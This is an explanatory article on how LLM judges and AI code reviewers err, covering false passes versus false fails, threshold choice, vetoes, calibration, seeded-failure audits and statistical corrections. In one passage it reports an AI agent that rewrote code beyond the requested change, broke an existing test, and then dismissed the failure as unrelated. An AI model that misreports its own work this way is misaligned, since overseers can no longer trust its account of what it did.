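Suppose an AI reviewer could block changes and reviewed 1,000 pull requests, 100 of them with a serious bug. Suppose it blocked 27% of the bad ones, the share of known bugs that GPT-5.2 found in one pass, and 2 in 15 of the good ones, as in the stricter reading of Imbue's test. It would block 27 bad changes and 120 good ones, so more than 80% of its blocks would be wrong. The two rates come from different models and tasks, and newer models may do better. But false fails can be even more common. In one benchmark, Jin and Chen's judges rejected at least a quarter of the correct solutions.

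A developer can dismiss a wrong comment in a moment, but a wrong block stops their work until a person intervenes, and they know which tool caused the delay. A bug that the tool missed may surface months later, if at all, and people may blame the author or the human reviewer instead. A vendor that wants developers to keep using its product therefore has a reason to avoid false fails, even if that means more false passes. Engineers told Pereira and colleagues that noisy comments discourage teams from using these tools, and the researchers warn that too much noise can make teams abandon them.

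Vendors could spare developers many false alarms by filtering out comments they are likely to reject. Lin and colleagues had moderate success training small language models to predict these rejections, reaching an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 76%. But such a filter might also learn to remove correct comments that developers often dismiss.

Copilot's design would also make a formal block awkward. Copilot can't read replies to its comments, so a developer couldn't clear a mistaken finding by explaining the error. Requesting another review might not help either, since GitHub warns that Copilot may repeat dismissed comments. If Copilot could request changes, someone would probably have to override it regularly.

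Mandatory fixes are also risky when another AI agent makes them. In one of Imbue's cases, the reviewer asked for more tests of a correct fix to how a web browser reads colours. A weaker agent added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test, and then dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes. Of the 15 working solutions, one got worse after an agent responded to the review.

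Imbue found that the weaker agent sometimes did serious damage when instructed to fix every issue, but the worst failures disappeared when it could skip issues it wasn't confident about. A comment also lets the agent skip an issue, while a request for changes pushes it to act. Imbue did not test formal verdicts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Vendors may also want people to remain responsible for the decision. GitHub argues in a blog post about Copilot that people should still handle some parts of a review, such as weighing trade-offs in a system's architecture and deciding whether a team should build something at all. This is a good reason not to give an AI reviewer the final word on every change, but a weaker reason to stop it from blocking a change that would, for example, expose customers' passwords.

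The same argument would count against letting Copilot approve changes, which GitHub now allows. GitHub does not explain in the announcement or documentation why Copilot can approve but not request changes. One plausible reason is that customers want faster merges, and an approval speeds up a merge while a request for changes delays it.

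## Ways to get more failing verdicts, and what each costs

A developer can get more failing verdicts from almost any judge by using a harsher prompt, a higher pass mark or a veto for dissenting judges. These repairs mainly move the pass threshold, so more good work fails along with the bad. Many published repairs turn out to be threshold changes too, including one that involved training a judge on nearly 100,000 examples. Showing the judge the right answer or letting it run the program can raise both TPR and TNR, because it helps the judge tell good work from bad.

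### When a piece of work should fail

Let p be the probability that a piece of work is bad, given everything the judge reported about it. Passing the work costs p × (cost of a false pass) on average, and failing it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false fail). Failing is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a false fail / (cost of a false fail + cost of a false pass).

If passing bad work and failing good work are equally harmful, a grader should fail work only when it is more likely bad than good. If passing bad work is ten times as harmful, the grader should fail work when the probability that it is bad exceeds about 9%.

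This rule can justify using a judge whose failing verdicts are mostly wrong. In the opening example, where 7.5% of the work was bad, the judge with the neutral threshold failed about 33% of all items, and only 16% of those were bad. Acting on these verdicts is still better than passing everything if a false pass is more than about five times as harmful as a false fail.

The neutral threshold is still not necessarily the best one, because items just below it are less likely to be bad than the average failed item. At the neutral point, the judge's impression fits good and bad work equally well, so an item there has a 7.5% chance of being bad, the same as any item before grading. The rule puts the threshold there if a false pass is about 12 times as harmful as a false fail. The table applies this reasoning to other ratios of harm, again assuming a d′ of 1.08 and two equal bell curves.

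| Harm of a false pass, relative to a false fail | TPR at the best threshold | TNR | Share failed | Failing verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 4% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 3.3 (the judge's original threshold) | 96% | 25% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 12 (the neutral threshold) | 70% | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| 100 | 8% | 99% | 92% | 8% |

In the last row, this judge does best by failing nearly everything. When false passes are that harmful, changing the threshold cannot replace a better judge.

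A false fail does little harm if a person takes a quick second look, but it can do a lot if an AI system rewrites the work in response. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested the second case by having a model revise its responses to detailed instructions, using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without a report raised the share from 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90%.

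### Harsher prompts

Asking a grader to be harsh lowers its scores. In a small test in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had the open model GPT-OSS 120B rate explanations by four models on a five-point scale for nine qualities, such as coherence and factuality. Most of the averages were above 4. Overton then added three lines to the prompt, including an instruction to act as "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". The average score fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on which model had written the explanations, and the scores spread over more of the scale. Scores for relevance stayed at almost exactly 5. The test had no correct scores to compare with, so it can't show whether the explanations that lost points were the weaker ones.

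Rules that set the threshold for failure can have a much larger effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges under strict and lenient versions of a safety rubric. Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed the verdict on 32% to 71% of the items, and more than 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges also changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear cases, so the effect was not limited to borderline ones.

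A general request for caution may do very little. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, judge other models' answers to trivia questions. When they told it to say yes only if an answer "is fully correct and you are certain of it", it passed 76% of one model's answers, down from 80%. It also failed 12.6% of the right answers, up from 11.2%.

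Longer prompts can change the kind of errors judges make without reducing the number of errors. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges detailed prompts, accuracy barely changed, but false passes fell from 81% to 52% of the errors. That is roughly six fewer false passes and six more false fails per 600 verdicts. Harsh prompts can also produce far too many failing verdicts, as they did when Jin and Chen's judges had to propose repairs.

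### Minimum scores for each criterion

An average can hide a failure. Work that scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 on four criteria averages 4, which is above many pass marks. Anthropic's application builder avoided this with a hard minimum for each of its evaluator's four criteria.

Adding criteria also causes more good work to fail. Suppose each criterion wrongly fails 5% of good work, and these errors are independent. Good work then passes all four criteria 81% of the time (0.95⁴), but passes all 27 only 25% of the time. Bad work with one fault, which the relevant criterion catches half the time, fails 57% of the time with four criteria and 87% with 27, but the increase comes from complaints about faults that aren't there. Real errors probably overlap, which would make both effects smaller.

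A minimum grade for a criterion also does nothing if the judge inflates that grade. Liu and colleagues' auditor gave a 3 or 4 where its written instructions called for a 1 or 2, so a minimum of 3 would not have caught those cases.

### Vetoes and pooled judges

Jain and colleagues tested a minority veto, which fails a comment on a student's program if at least four of fourteen judges fail it. The veto failed 30.9% of the bad comments (TNR), compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and passed 95.5% of the good ones (TPR). Out of 1,000 comments with 75 bad ones, it would catch about 23 of the bad ones and wrongly fail about 42 good ones.

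Requiring fewer votes to fail a comment would catch more invalid comments but wrongly fail many more valid ones. Between 71% and 74% of the invalid comments were caught by at least one of the fourteen judges, but only about 58% of the valid ones were passed by all fourteen. If a single vote were enough, the system would catch about 54 of the 75 invalid comments and wrongly fail up to 388 valid ones. That is as many as 11 more false fails for each additional invalid comment caught. The true number of false fails is probably lower, because some judgments had no usable label and would not have counted as votes.

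No voting rule could catch the remaining 26% to 29% of the invalid comments, because every judge missed them. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four votes worked best, and the best number could differ for other judges or tasks.

Pooling complaints from several reviewers lets any one of them fail the work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many came with the 22 additional catches, and a reviewer that objected to every sentence would also have a high detection rate.

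A vote helps tell good work from bad only if the judges make different mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that for 99% of the agent runs, at least one judge in their pool was right, but a majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the middle verdict of three general models never beat the best single model and was up to 12.8 points less accurate.

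Yue and Vance had better results with a jury of five smaller judges. They set the jury to pass about as many wrong answers as single judges did at one of their stricter settings. The jury then failed 16% of one model's right answers, compared with 26% to 29% for the single judges, and 30% of another model's, compared with 41% to 43%.

### Using the probabilities behind a score

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. Most systems keep only the most likely one. Suppose the pass mark is 4, and a judge assigns a probability of 15% to a score of 2, 35% to 3, 40% to 4 and 10% to 5. The work passes because 4 is the most likely score. But the average score is 3.45, and if the probabilities can be trusted, there is a 50% chance that the score should be below the pass mark.

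The average score preserves differences that the most likely score hides. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately, without writing out its reasoning, the average raised its accuracy from 84% to 88% on one benchmark. The most likely scores were tied in 17% of the pairs, and the better answer had the higher average in 72% of those.

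Asking the judge to reason before scoring reduced this benefit, because it made the judge's probabilities cluster around one score. Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse method, which gives a low score if the judge assigns it even a 1% chance. For GPT-4o, this was barely more accurate than using the most likely score. These results measure how well the judge ranks answers, not its TPR or TNR, which still depend on where someone sets the pass mark.

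Yue and Vance measured how moving the pass mark affects both rates. Their judge answered yes or no to whether an answer was correct, and they varied how high the probability of "yes" had to be for the answer to pass. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B judging answers by Llama 3.1 8B, 83% of which were right.

| Required probability of "yes" | Answers passed | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
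| 0.50 (default) | 80% | 87% | 51% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 74% | 82% |
| 0.94 | 49% | 58% | 94% |
| 0.98 | 37% | 44% | 98% |

Raising the mark from 0.50 to 0.80 added about two false fails for each additional wrong answer caught, while raising it from 0.94 to 0.98 added about 17. A moderate increase can therefore be worthwhile even when a large one is not. The useful marks are so high because the judge is overconfident, so a developer has to compare its probabilities with human labels before using them in the cost rule.

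Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking such a judge for a graded score instead of a verdict, and setting the pass mark separately. The developer then controls the pass mark, but has few places to set it if the judge uses only a few scores.

Human-scored examples can show where the pass mark belongs. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits a straight line, corrected score = α + β × judge's score, in which α corrects for leniency or severity and β for scale compression. If α is −4.5 and β is 2, a pass mark of 3 on the corrected scale corresponds to a raw score of 3.75, so a judge that only gives 3s, 4s and 5s would fail everything it scored 3. With a positive β, the correction doesn't change how the work is ranked, so for pass/fail purposes it is the same as choosing a new pass mark.

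A new version of the judge can make the correction obsolete. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) advises recalibrating only if the scores have merely shifted up or down. If the ranking of items has changed, the new judge has to score them again, and if it no longer distinguishes between them, its scores should not be used.

### Why a fixed quota of failures works badly

Yue and Vance chose two of their pass marks so that about 50% of a model's answers would pass at one and about 35% at the other. These quotas force errors whenever they differ from the share of answers that are good. If a share A of the answers passes and a share g is good, even a perfect judge must fail at least 1 − A/g of the good answers when A is smaller than g. When A is larger than g, the judge must pass at least (A − g)/(1 − g) of the bad answers.

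Suppose a perfect judge has to fail exactly 7.5% of every batch:

| Bad work in the batch | Good work it must fail | Bad work it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 62.5% |

A quota therefore makes a judge fail more of a model's right answers as the model improves, and it hides any decline by keeping the share of failing verdicts the same. With the quota of about 35%, Yue and Vance's judge failed 47% of the right answers from a model that was right 65% of the time, and 56% of those from the model that was right 83% of the time. Percentile grades have the same weakness if the judge follows them strictly. A quota makes more sense for choosing which items people should check when they have time for only a fixed number.

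False fails can do more damage if they all affect the same kind of work. Yue and Vance used the judge's verdicts to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions or say "I don't know". A passed answer earned 1 point, a failed one 0 and "I don't know" half a point. Llama correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but at the strictest setting the judge failed 11 of those answers. On new questions, the trained model said "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it could name before training. When the researchers blocked that reply, the model gave the right capital for 94% of them.

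The 12 verdicts had a large effect even at a more moderate setting, where the grader passed as many answers as an answer key would. When Yue and Vance changed only those verdicts by hand, from all passes to all fails, the share of known former capitals that Llama refused to name rose from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the problem, because the judges doubted the same answers.

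### Giving the judge something to compare the work with

A reference answer can greatly improve a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones when a question has one right answer, but it can worsen that ability when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested a judge on 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained an error, and varied what else the judge saw.

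| Material shown with the summary | Correct sentences passed (TPR) | Faulty sentences failed (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 93% |
| The original article | 69% | 84% |
| A correct reference summary | 15% | 95% |
| The article and the reference summary | 30% | 93% |

The judge gave almost every summary a failing verdict when it didn't have the article. Giving it the article reduced false fails far more than it reduced the TNR, so the judge got better at telling good summaries from bad ones. Adding a correct reference summary undid most of that improvement, probably because the judge treated any fact missing from the reference as an error. The test covered one judge and one collection of summaries, but repeated runs gave almost the same result.

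In a test on 1,100 factual claims, giving judges the source documents improved accuracy more than using a more expensive judge. Three judges had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Clear criteria can reduce false complaints. A further experiment on 166 answers varied whether the judge saw the source, the question and a list of requirements. The source accounted for the whole increase in errors found, while the requirements reduced false complaints by an average of 3.6 per faultless answer. Narrow yes/no questions may therefore be better at protecting good work than at catching bad work. Fewer false complaints still make failing verdicts more useful, and a developer can then set a stricter threshold, accepting some extra false complaints to catch more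 errors.

### Running the work

Anthropic's evaluator clicked through each application instead of only reading its code. Before each stage of a project, the evaluator and the agent that wrote the code agreed on specific behaviours to test. The evaluator was too lenient at first, so the engineer read its logs for verdicts they disagreed with and revised the prompt to address them. For a related evaluator that graded website designs, the engineer supplied example designs with detailed score breakdowns, which made its grades more consistent and closer to the engineer's preferences.

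The retuning probably changed both the evaluator's threshold and its discrimination. An instruction not to excuse a known bug makes the evaluator stricter, while testing unusual inputs can reveal bugs it would otherwise miss. Anthropic published no TPR or TNR, so the size of each effect is unknown. The retuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly. When a newer model wrote the code, the engineer found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably. This is consistent with the cost rule, because a failing verdict is less likely to be right when little of the work is bad.

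Jin and Chen used test runs to remove unjustified failing verdicts. When a judge failed a function and proposed a repair, their filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on tests GPT-4o wrote from the requirement.

| Original code | Proposed repair | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Pass, because the repair was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Pass, because the repair broke working code |
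| Fails | Passes | Fail |
| Fails | Fails | Up to two more rounds with the benchmark's tests only, then the original verdict if still unresolved |

The next table shows TPR and then TNR on HumanEval. The first column of results is from prompting for a verdict only. The other two are from prompting for a verdict, an explanation and a repair, and show results before and after filtering.

| Judge | Verdict only | With repair, unfiltered | With repair, filtered |
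|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% / 98% | 29% / 100% | 77% / 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% / 98% | 54% / 98% | 91% / 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% / 91% | 75% / 92% | 94% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% / 83% | 18% / 95% | 73% / 94% |

For Claude, Gemini and Llama, the strict prompt with the filter was clearly better than simply asking for a verdict. GPT-4o gained little. The filter can only turn fails into passes, so Gemini's slightly higher TNR after filtering is probably variation between runs.

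These results depend heavily on good tests. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, which the correct solutions are supposed to pass. A developer who already has such tests could just run them on the code. With only the tests that GPT-4o wrote, the improvement would probably be smaller. On QuixBugs, a benchmark with fewer tests, the filter raised the false-pass rate by 2.5 percentage points for four of the five judges.

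### Training a judge to fail bad work

Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen models to judge recordings of AI agents using a computer. Several strong models labelled the training runs, and the researchers kept only the runs on which nearly all the labels agreed. They balanced successes and failures, trained the judges on about 97,000 examples, then trained them further on failed runs that looked successful.

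| Judge | TPR, all runs | TNR, all runs | TPR, hard runs | TNR, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, after | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

The smaller model's balanced accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.3% on all runs, but a change of threshold could explain the whole improvement. By the signal detection formulas, its d′, which measures discrimination, fell from about 2.5 to 2.2, while the larger model's stayed at about 2.1. However, d′ is imprecise when a TPR is as close to 100% as the smaller model's was. On three outside benchmarks, balanced accuracy was roughly unchanged, and Sun and colleagues describe the effect as "a relocated operating point". The training is still useful for a developer who needs a cheap judge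 with a sensible threshold. Judging all the benchmark's runs cost $1.36 with the smaller model and about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Developers can also train a model to find faults instead of giving verdicts, for example on code in which people have planted bugs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which trained critic models found more bugs in model-written code than people working alone, but also reported some that did not exist.

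Finding real faults in research papers has proved much harder. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also cites a 2025 test in which no model found more than 21.1% of the errors serious enough to need a published correction. No more than 6.1% of the errors each model reported were among these. By the cost rule, failing a paper because of one reported error would make sense only if a false pass were more than 15 times as harmful as a false fail. Newer models may do better, and some of the other reported errors may have been real faults that nobody had corrected.

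## How to check whether the failure rate is right

A judge has a healthy failure rate if the share of work it fails is close to the share that is bad (the base rate), and if the work it fails is the bad work. A developer who has set a strict threshold because false passes are especially harmful should expect a higher failure rate. A judge can match the base rate and still fail the wrong items, because false passes lower the number of failing verdicts and false fails raise it, so equal numbers of each cancel out. For example, a program that failed 7.5% of outputs at random would match a base rate of 7.5% but still pass 92.5% of the bad outputs.

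The judge in the opening example, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, would have the correct failure rate if 5.1% of the work were bad, although it would still pass three quarters of the bad items. If only 2% were bad, it would fail 4.4% of the work and look too severe. Lee and colleagues show that a judge's raw pass rate is too high when the share of good work is below (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), which is 94.9% for this judge, and too low when the share is above it.

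### The audit step by step

1. Draw a random sample of the work the judge actually grades, and have people label each item good or bad without seeing the judge's verdict. The share they label bad estimates the base rate, and the judge's verdicts on the good items give its TPR.
2. Have the judge grade a set of seeded failures and calculate its TNR from them. Record what kind of fault each one contains.
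3. Report TPR and TNR separately, each with an interval and the number of items behind it, along with the judge's exact model version and prompt.
4. Repeat the audit after any change to the judge model, its prompt or the model whose work it grades.

The judge should not be tuned on the audit items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt counts as tuning, because the judge's error rate on those items will then be lower than its error rate on everything else.

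The second step is needed because bad work is often rare. At a base rate of 7.5%, 200 random items contain about 15 bad ones. The standard error of a rate measured on m items is √(rate × (1 − rate) / m). For a TNR of 25% measured on 15 items, that is 11 percentage points. If the judge gave failing verdicts to 4 of the 15, the 95% interval for its TNR would run from about 11% to 52%. With 200 seeded failures, the standard error drops to 3 points, and a judge that gave failing verdicts to 50 of them would have an interval of about 20% to 31%. Finding 200 bad items by random sampling would take nearly 2,700 labels.

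If the judge makes no errors on a small set, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too low. Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind each rate before calculating the interval.

These intervals assume that the judge's errors are independent, but often they aren't. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and denied credit for 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. After allowing for clustering by question, Zhu calculated a 95% interval of 5.5% to 15.5% for the 10.4% error rate. That is more than twice as wide as it would be if the roughly 800 verdicts on missing points were independent. For the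 same reason, a test that uses 200 copies of one fault is much weaker than a test that uses 200 different faults.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A TNR measured on seeded failures is only useful if the judge catches them about as often as it catches naturally occurring failures. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested both kinds on a system in which GPT-5.1 answers questions by querying a database and a confidence score decides whether to show or withhold each answer. The score combines fixed rules, agreement among repeated answers and an LLM judge's findings. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The system withheld all the answers with errors covered by a fixed rule, such as an invented table, and 70% to 90% of those with errors left to the LLM judge. It withheld only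 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 produced on its own.

Even the results with planted errors overstated how well the system detected them, because it had already withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before they were altered. When Venkat and Anjali planted a wrong calculation, such as a sum in place of an average, the system withheld 75% of the altered answers. Of the 37 answers it had not withheld originally, it withheld 26 (70%) after the change. An audit should therefore have the judge grade both versions of each item. If the judge fails both, its verdict on the altered version is no evidence that it detected the planted error.

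The labels could account for some of the gap between planted and real errors. GPT-5.4 decided which real answers were wrong, and if it was too strict, some of the errors that the system "missed" were correct answers. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled the same answers with a rebuilt version of this labeller, 114 answers changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The rebuilt labeller also excluded different answers as unclear. With the new labels, GPT-5.1's measured accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. If an audit replaces its human labels with those of a lenient model, its labels can be too lenient as well.

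*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found a similar gap in AI reviews of research papers. Every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted.

Planted errors can look realistic without being representative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of the model-written faulty programs for students' work, and rated them more plausible than the real ones. But the model mostly produced clean, textbook mistakes with a single cause, while students' errors were messier. A judge that does well on planted errors like these could still do badly on real ones.

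Planted errors can also be harder to spot than other errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could spot fake citations made in several ways. Those written by a language model were the hardest for all three models in that comparison. The true negative rate from a seeded audit therefore depends on what produced the failures and how.

The TNR also depends on the mix of faults in the test set. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a medical benchmark's original grader caught 91% of the planted faults but passed all 38 cases in which an AI agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The figure would have been higher if the set had contained fewer of those cases. A rule-based checker also found this fault in nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had passed. A separate TNR for each kind of fault would reveal a weakness like this, which an average can hide.

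*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the test set must consist of errors made by the generator, the model whose work the judge grades. A developer can collect these errors by giving the generator tasks with known answers and keeping the answers it gets wrong. If no such tasks exist, the developer can use past outputs that people rejected, though most of these will be failures that were easy for people to notice.

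The few bad items in the random sample provide a rough check on the seeded ones. Suppose a judge catches 60% of the seeded failures but only 4 of the 15 real ones. If it also caught 60% of real failures on average, it would catch four or fewer out of 15 only about 1% of the time, so the seeded failures are almost certainly too easy to catch.

### Correcting the observed pass rate

Once the error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect from the judge's pass rate. As in the opening example, the pass rate equals g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR), where g is the share of good work. Subtracting 1 − TNR leaves g × (TPR + TNR − 1), so

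g = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. The judge in the opening example passed 3,777 of 4,000 outputs, or 94.425%. The formula gives (0.94425 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.19425 / 0.21 = 92.5%, which is the true share.

The correction works perfectly here only because all three inputs are exact. The denominator is 0.21, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. If the judge passed 95.4% of the outputs instead of 94.4%, the estimate would be 97.3%, and at 93.4% it would be 87.7%. An observed rate of 97% would give an impossible 105%, a sign that at least one input is wrong. For a judge like Claude Opus 4.8 on Sun and colleagues' full set of agent runs, the denominator is 0.80, so a one-point error grows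 only to 1.25 points.

Errors in TPR and TNR also matter. TPR matters more in this example because most of the work is good, so a small error in TPR affects many more items than a larger one in TNR. For this judge, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels would put only about a fifth of them on bad work. That division suits estimating the corrected pass rate as precisely as possible, but checking whether the judge catches failures requires far more bad items.

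A developer with human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of a random sample that people accepted. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats this simple estimate, given the same number of labels. In the easiest case, where half the work is good, a judge with equal TPR and TNR needs both to exceed about 85%. They tested seven judges on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better answer. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

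### Estimating judges and generators together

Jain and colleagues extend the same equation to many judges and generators. They had 14 models grade one another's feedback and their own, which produced 196 observed pass rates. The equation predicts each pass rate from three numbers: the share of the generator's feedback that is valid, and the judge's TPR and TNR. There are 42 unknowns in total, one for each generator and two for each judge. The researchers search for the values that best reproduce the 196 pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels where those exist.

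Without human labels, the largest error in a generator's estimated quality was 15.8 percentage points. Pass rates alone don't show whether the judge is lenient or the generator is good, so the search tends to settle on values that keep the judges' leniency. With one fully labelled generator, the method did about as well as the best voting rule. With five, Jain and colleagues report a maximum error of 1.2 points on the generator left out. Only six generators had human labels, so each of these tests covered a single generator, and the 1.2 is in effect an average over six tests.

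That result is good but less impressive than it looks, because the generators had similar acceptance rates. People accepted between 92.8% and 95.4% of the feedback from five of the six, and 86.5% from GPT-4. Guessing each generator's rate from the average of the other five, without using a judge, would have given an average error of 2.3 percentage points.

The method also assumes that a judge has the same TPR and TNR for every generator. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that a judge's ability to detect bad feedback might depend on which model wrote it. Without the assumption, labels for old models would not help estimate the quality of a new one.

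### Error rates change with the generator

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and judges, and gave the judges no reference answers. Gupta and Joshi cite its finding that Qwen2.5-72B's TNR in mathematics fell from 68% to 17% when the generator changed from Llama 3.1 8B to the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same trend in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The study compared generators on problems that all of them had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger models' errors were not simply on different questions. Weak models more often contradicted themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. TPR changed much less, and rose slightly for stronger generators.

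Suppose a developer measures this judge's TNR on the weaker model's errors, gets 68%, and uses it to correct the stronger model's pass rate. Assume that 80% of the stronger model's answers are right and that the judge's TPR is 95%. The judge would pass 92.6% of all the answers. The formula would raise this to 96.2%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected figure.

Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows TPR + TNR − 1, the denominator of the correction. It is 0 for a judge that cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and 1 for a perfect judge.

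| Judge and subject | Grading Gemma 3 12B | Grading Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The differences were too large to be due to chance in biology, though they could be in mathematics. Mistral Large showed the same pattern as Gemma 4, so a judge failing to notice errors from its own model family cannot be the whole explanation. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both generators, one corrected comparison ranked the more accurate model below the less accurate one with high confidence.

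Jain and colleagues' assumption may have held well enough among six generators of similar quality. The new results suggest that it will fail for a new model much stronger than the labelled ones, which is the case where it matters most. The judge will probably miss more of that model's errors than the old TNR implies, which would make the estimate too favourable. A developer can check this by labelling some of the new model's outputs, but that requires some of the labelling the method was meant to avoid.

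### Why high agreement with people does not certify a judge

Many researchers take a simpler approach: they check that a judge agrees with human raters on a sample, report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and then treat the judge's scores as if people had given them. For the example judge, kappa would be only 0.24, which is a better warning than its accuracy of 90.7%. But kappa does not distinguish false passes from false fails, and a judge with a high kappa can still have a bias that matters.

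Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their average scores did not differ significantly between topics. On a random sample of 120 essays, the average score of six language models agreed with the raters' scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial" agreement. But in a standard test, the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The models had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high and another about 0.06 points too low on a five-point scale. Errors this small barely affect kappa, but with hundreds of essays they are enough to produce a false finding.

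In Arawjo's simulations, better agreement could make false findings more likely. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. A plausible reason is that random errors hide a noisy judge's bias, so when a judge is more consistent, a test is more likely to mistake its bias for a real difference. For pass/fail verdicts, higher kappa lowered the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 a test could still report a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time.

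Reliability statistics that need no human labels are an even weaker check. Zhu calculated one that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, even though Claude accepted a tenth of the points that were missing from the answers. The values were so close because the statistic depended mainly on how much the answers varied.

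### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human labels to correct the judge's results rather than to approve the judge. The judge grades everything, and people label a random sample of it. On that sample, the developer subtracts the human pass rate from the judge's pass rate. The difference shows how much the judge overrates the work on average, and the developer subtracts it from the judge's overall pass rate.

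In the opening example, the judge passes 94.4% of the outputs. In a typical random sample of 200, it would pass 189 (94.5%) and people would pass 185 (92.5%). The judge's pass rate in the sample is 2 points too high, so subtracting 2 points from 94.4% gives a corrected pass rate of 92.4%. This method does not divide by TPR + TNR − 1, so it does not magnify errors the way the Rogan–Gladen formula does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method is more precise than that formula in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

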